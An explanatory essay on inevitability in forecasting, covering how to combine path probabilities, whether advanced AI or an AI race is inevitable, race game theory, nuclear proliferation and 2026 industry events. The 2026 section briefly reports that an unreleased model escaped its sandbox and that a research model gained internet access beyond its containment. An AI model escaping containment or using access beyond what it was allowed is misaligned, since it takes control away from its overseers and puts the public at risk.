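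- Academic studies of devil's advocacy, in which somebody argues against the group's view on purpose, found that it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident than before.

In two experiments reported in Tetlock's 2005 book, people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions, as one would expect if scenarios lead people to give too much probability to too many outcomes. Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they may have to face, not to predict. That is a fair description of the purpose, but a minister who has read about four futures still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each, and she will do that badly if the exercise has made all four seem likelier than they are.

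Artner and colleagues also examined 63 papers by US intelligence agencies, most of them from 2013 and July 2014. They found signs of a structured technique in 18. Many of the other papers were well informed and useful, but they generally predicted a single outcome and assumed current trends would continue. The CIA papers among them did not state or question the assumptions behind that view. So the typical error was to take continuity for granted rather than to predict an inevitable upheaval. The papers that used techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and implications.

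This is encouraging, but it does not show that the techniques caused the difference. The analysts who used them may have been more open-minded to begin with, or had more time or a more uncertain subject. The reviewers judged quality themselves and did not check which papers turned out to be correct. Artner and colleagues intended the study as a pilot for a larger one, which the agencies did not fund.

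According to *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025), intelligence services in different NATO countries teach and apply the techniques in different ways, and researchers who overlook this misjudge how well the techniques work. A Key Assumptions Check may be a two-day workshop in one agency and a form to fill in at another, so a good result for the workshop would be little evidence that the form works.

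On this evidence, the techniques probably lead analysts to consider more outcomes, since the instructions require it. Nobody has shown that they improve the accuracy of forecasts about whether an outcome is inevitable. They are still worth using when the judgment matters and they take only an afternoon, provided that the analyst checks her probabilities afterwards.

### Counting steps and counting routes

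One such check needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose an analyst thinks that a president is bound to fall. Strikes will spread, the police will refuse to break them up, the army will stay in its barracks, the ruling party will split, and the president will resign. She considers each step 90% likely, given that the steps before it have happened. The chance that all five happen is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

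Each step seemed almost certain, yet the probability of all of them happening is not much more than 50%. This is easy to miss in a good story, because each event leads so naturally to the next that the listener doesn't multiply the probabilities.

But 59% is the chance of this *path*, not the chance that the president falls. He might also lose power through a banking crisis, a lost vote of confidence and so on. If a second path also has a 59% chance and is independent of the first, he survives only if both fail:

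1 − (0.41 × 0.41) = 83%

A third path of the same kind raises the figure to 93%, and a fourth raises it to 97%. So an outcome can be hard to avoid even when each story about how it will happen is doubtful. An analyst who argues against each story in turn and concludes that the president is safe has made the opposite mistake.

Real paths are rarely independent. Suppose both of these begin with the same step, the spread of strikes, and differ only in the four that follow. The chance that he falls is then 79%, not 83%. If they share the first four steps and differ only in the last, it is 65%, only slightly higher than for a single path. Ten paths that all depend on the army staying in its barracks provide much less certainty than ten independent paths would.

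The number of steps the analyst chooses can also distort her estimate. If she splits the same path into ten steps and again gives each one 90%, the result falls to 35%. Smaller steps should have higher probabilities, about 95% each in this case, but people may not raise them enough. Dividing a path into steps can therefore make an outcome look too unlikely, while the alternatives can look too likely when they are divided into scenarios. It is safer to do the calculation at two levels of detail and check whether the answers agree.

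Listing the routes also helps in judging whether anyone's choices matter. The president's risk of ruin is 83% if the two routes are independent and 79% if both begin with the strikes. These forecasts are only four points apart, but a single decision could remove the risk only in the second case. Closing one of two independent routes lowers his risk to 59%, while settling the strikes in the first week closes both routes and lowers it to zero.

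## Is advanced AI, or a race to build it, inevitable?

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody will build it soon whatever anyone else does, or that companies and governments have no choice but to race for it. "Advanced AI" here means systems more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, which many writers call superintelligence. These three claims need separate evidence, because someone can believe that superintelligence will certainly exist by 2300 and also that a treaty could delay it until 2060.

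### Built eventually

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the "technological completion conjecture" in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He suggested that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

There is a fairly strong case that advanced AI is inevitable. Human brains show that matter can be intelligent, no known law of physics limits intelligence to brains, and intelligence is useful enough that somebody will keep trying to build it. Over a few centuries there would be many possible builders and methods, so a single abandoned project or national ban would make little difference.

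But the conjecture has no deadline, so a technology's absence so far can't refute it. A permanent worldwide ban on AI research, while other science continued, would be a counterexample. It is hard to imagine such a ban lasting for centuries, but easier to imagine one lasting twenty years. Bostrom himself has recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which makes sense only if people can influence when each one arrives.

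### Built soon, whatever anyone does

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society, largely regardless of what people choose. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version in a 1967 essay. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that technologies tend to appear in a fixed order because each depends on earlier ones. He also thought determinism best fitted the period of history when capitalism had unleashed technical change but the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. If he was right, better institutions would make technology less of an independent force.

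A more recent theory, military–economic adaptationism, adds competition as the mechanism. A country is free to refuse a new weapon, but it may then lose a war to a country that adopted it, and a company that refuses a cheaper method may go bankrupt. Those who refuse are eliminated over time, so useful technologies spread even if most people would have preferred to do without them.

Japan's history supports this theory but also shows its limits. In the seventeenth century its rulers sharply restricted the making of firearms and closed the country to most foreigners. Japan held out against competition for some two hundred years, until American warships forced it open in the 1850s. It then rearmed with modern weapons within a few decades. We cannot use a theory that works on the scale of centuries to predict whether superintelligence will arrive in 2029 or 2049. If researchers need another ten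 years to learn how to control such systems, a ten-year delay would be extremely valuable, even if superintelligence is certain to come eventually.

The theory also assumes that a technology helps whoever adopts it. A rifle usually does, but an AI system that its makers cannot control might not.

Recent progress has been fast. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd evaluated 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Todd had been more bullish than most, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

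This is a good reason to expect superintelligence sooner than most people did two years ago. But developers made this progress with enormous sums of money and few legal limits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) covers a single day in September 2026 when OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a leaked prospectus from its rival Anthropic described a path to more than $2 trillion. Todd's results show how fast AI advances under these conditions, but not how fast it would advance if governments restricted the money or the computer chips. With so much money at stake, though, governments may well be reluctant to try.

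### The argument for taking part

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite its dangers. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought stopping it would be risky and very difficult. They argued that the benefits were huge, the cost of building it fell every year, and more and more groups were trying, so preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

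Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concludes in its constitution for Claude that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

The argument that AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should help build it, is reasonable if the premise is true and if one more careful developer does not speed up the race much. The second condition is easy to overlook. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they worried about safety at OpenAI. Each decision may have been sensible on its own, but together they created three well-funded competitors where there might have been one, which made the premise more nearly true.

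Governments make a similar argument about countries. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He was stating a policy, which a president can change, rather than making a forecast. In the same week he had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe.

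Researchers have worried for years about talk of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict, from the dangers of merely describing AI development as a race. They suggested that researchers describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that American claims about a race to superintelligence were much stronger than the evidence that China was in one.

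Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. The companies had an interest in the story, but that doesn't make it false. A collection of essays from Cambridge University raises a more serious objection. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors warn that the idea of a race is powerful mainly because it can become self-fulfilling, rather than because it is accurate.

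### How belief in a race can create one

A simple game shows how this could happen. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or to race, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will hold back. On average, holding back gives A 3*p*, and racing gives A 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when

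3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > ½

Suppose each developer is 60% confident that the other will hold back. Holding back has an expected value of 1.8 and racing 1.6, so both hold back and get 3 each. Now suppose that alarming speeches lower their confidence to 40%. Holding back now has an expected value of 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race and get 1 each. The speeches changed only the developers' confidence in each other, not their greed or the technology, but each now sees the other racing and concludes that the speeches were right.

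Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Something similar happened in the Second World War. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, so the Americans were racing largely against an imagined rival, and they kept working after Germany surrendered.

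If a developer who races alone gets 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is one point more than the 3*p* from holding back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer will race even if speeches or reassurances have made it certain that the other won't, so both end up with 1 although both would have preferred 3.

If racing alone has a payoff of *T*, and *T* is less than 3, a developer should hold back only when the probability *p* that its rival will hold back is greater than 1/(4 − *T*). When *T* is 2.5, the developer must be more than 67% sure that its rival will hold back, and when *T* is 2.9, more than 91% sure. So restraint can fail even in a stag hunt if the temptation to race is strong and trust is only moderate.

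Extra competitors make restraint harder too, just as extra steps make a chain of events less likely. Suppose one racer is enough to make everyone else's restraint fail, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is above one half with five rivals but well below it with ten. A developer who would hold back against five rivals should therefore race against ten.

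An agreement can change the developers' payoffs as well as their beliefs. If inspectors in the prisoner's dilemma had a 50% chance of catching a lone racer, and penalties then cut its payoff from 4 to 0, racing alone would be worth 2 on average. The game would again be a stag hunt, where moderate trust is enough for cooperation. Real developers also choose many times, and if they can see and respond to what their rivals do, cooperation is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

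### Which game are they playing?

Much of the dispute about racing is over these payoffs. People who think that the first country with superintelligence will dominate the others believe that being the only one to race has a very high payoff. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, replied that if superintelligence is likely to destroy everyone, including the people who built it, winning is worth nothing. A developer would then gain nothing by racing, even if a rival raced.

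Two developers may also disagree about which game they are in. One who expects AI to be easy to control puts the prize at 4, while another puts it at 0. Evidence about how dangerous the systems are could therefore do as much as trust between competitors to prevent a race, so a developer who cares about safety has a reason to share it with rivals.

Grace also objected that people dismissed slowing down AI as impossible before they had seriously considered it. She listed valuable technologies that societies have restricted or barely pursued. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes about 500,000 deaths a year. Countries have made little use of human cloning or human genetic engineering, though no treaty requires all of them to abstain.

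Sceptics can answer that hardly any of these technologies would have given a country a quick advantage over an enemy. Biological weapons, which Grace includes, are a harder case for her argument. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran a huge programme for about two decades. An AI agreement without reliable inspection could fail in the same way. The Soviet Union gained little from racing alone, though, and the United States does not seem to have lost much by giving up its own biological weapons in 1969.

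Opponents of a pause raise two further problems. The first is that if only the most careful developers stop, the less careful ones will take the lead. This is a good objection to a pause by one company, but a much weaker one to a pause that binds all developers. The second is that chipmakers would keep producing chips during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, with fewer chances to notice problems along the way. How serious that would be depends on how long the pause lasted and whether it also limited the supply of chips.

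### Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

Kennedy gave the warning while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he was not assuming that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that summer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, since some governments may never have wanted the bomb very much. But a 1963 prediction that every capable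 country would be forced to join the race would have been wrong.

The same history is less reassuring about the leaders of a race. Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of them.

AI may also be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and conspicuous plants can produce, whereas anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses no consumer products, but one that gives up advanced AI may lose a great deal of income and medical research. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, expects models from around the world to come close to today's most advanced ones and become widely available. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International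 Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI that matches people across most tasks. It proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Governments could count and control these chips, like uranium, more easily than software, although better methods may let developers do more with fewer of them.

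### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 tested some of these claims. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting that month. Siddiqui noted that agreement might be hard to reach.

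OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). When training resumed, it ran without live internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

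So competition does not make it impossible for a leading company to stop. But the pause lasted only eleven days, too short for a rival to gain much, and it did not cover the rest of the business. On September 29, during the pause, OpenAI presented new products at its developer conference. A company that can pause for eleven days may still be unable to pause for a year, and one company's pause is little evidence of whether several would stop together.

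On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had just ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" to refer to all AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, and Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Trump also used the occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord shows that fierce competitors can quickly agree on a common text, but not whether they would agree to stop, because it was meant to let them all keep going.

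Altman and Brockman, two of the three men who had called superintelligence so hard to stop in 2023, made a more demanding proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). They still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wanted to limit how far it could surpass people. Developers would have to show at each agreed threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out, they did not say where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it. They also said that OpenAI's own pause had hurt its competitive position, and that a company holding back alone can fall behind.

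Altman and Brockman are describing the game above and proposing to change it. OpenAI would benefit from rules that slow its competitors, so they have a stake in the proposal. Still, people who believed that no agreement could affect the pace of AI would have little reason to propose one. For the proposal to work, rivals would need to know who checks the evidence and what happens to a company that ignores the result. Without inspection and penalties, a promise to hold back does little to change the payoffs or build trust.

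Even a firm agreement among American companies would leave out China. Trump and Xi agreed to share information and coordinate on safety, but did not agree to slow down. Nobody has yet tried a joint American and Chinese pause, so both those who say it would fail and those who say it could succeed are relying on theory and comparisons with other technologies.
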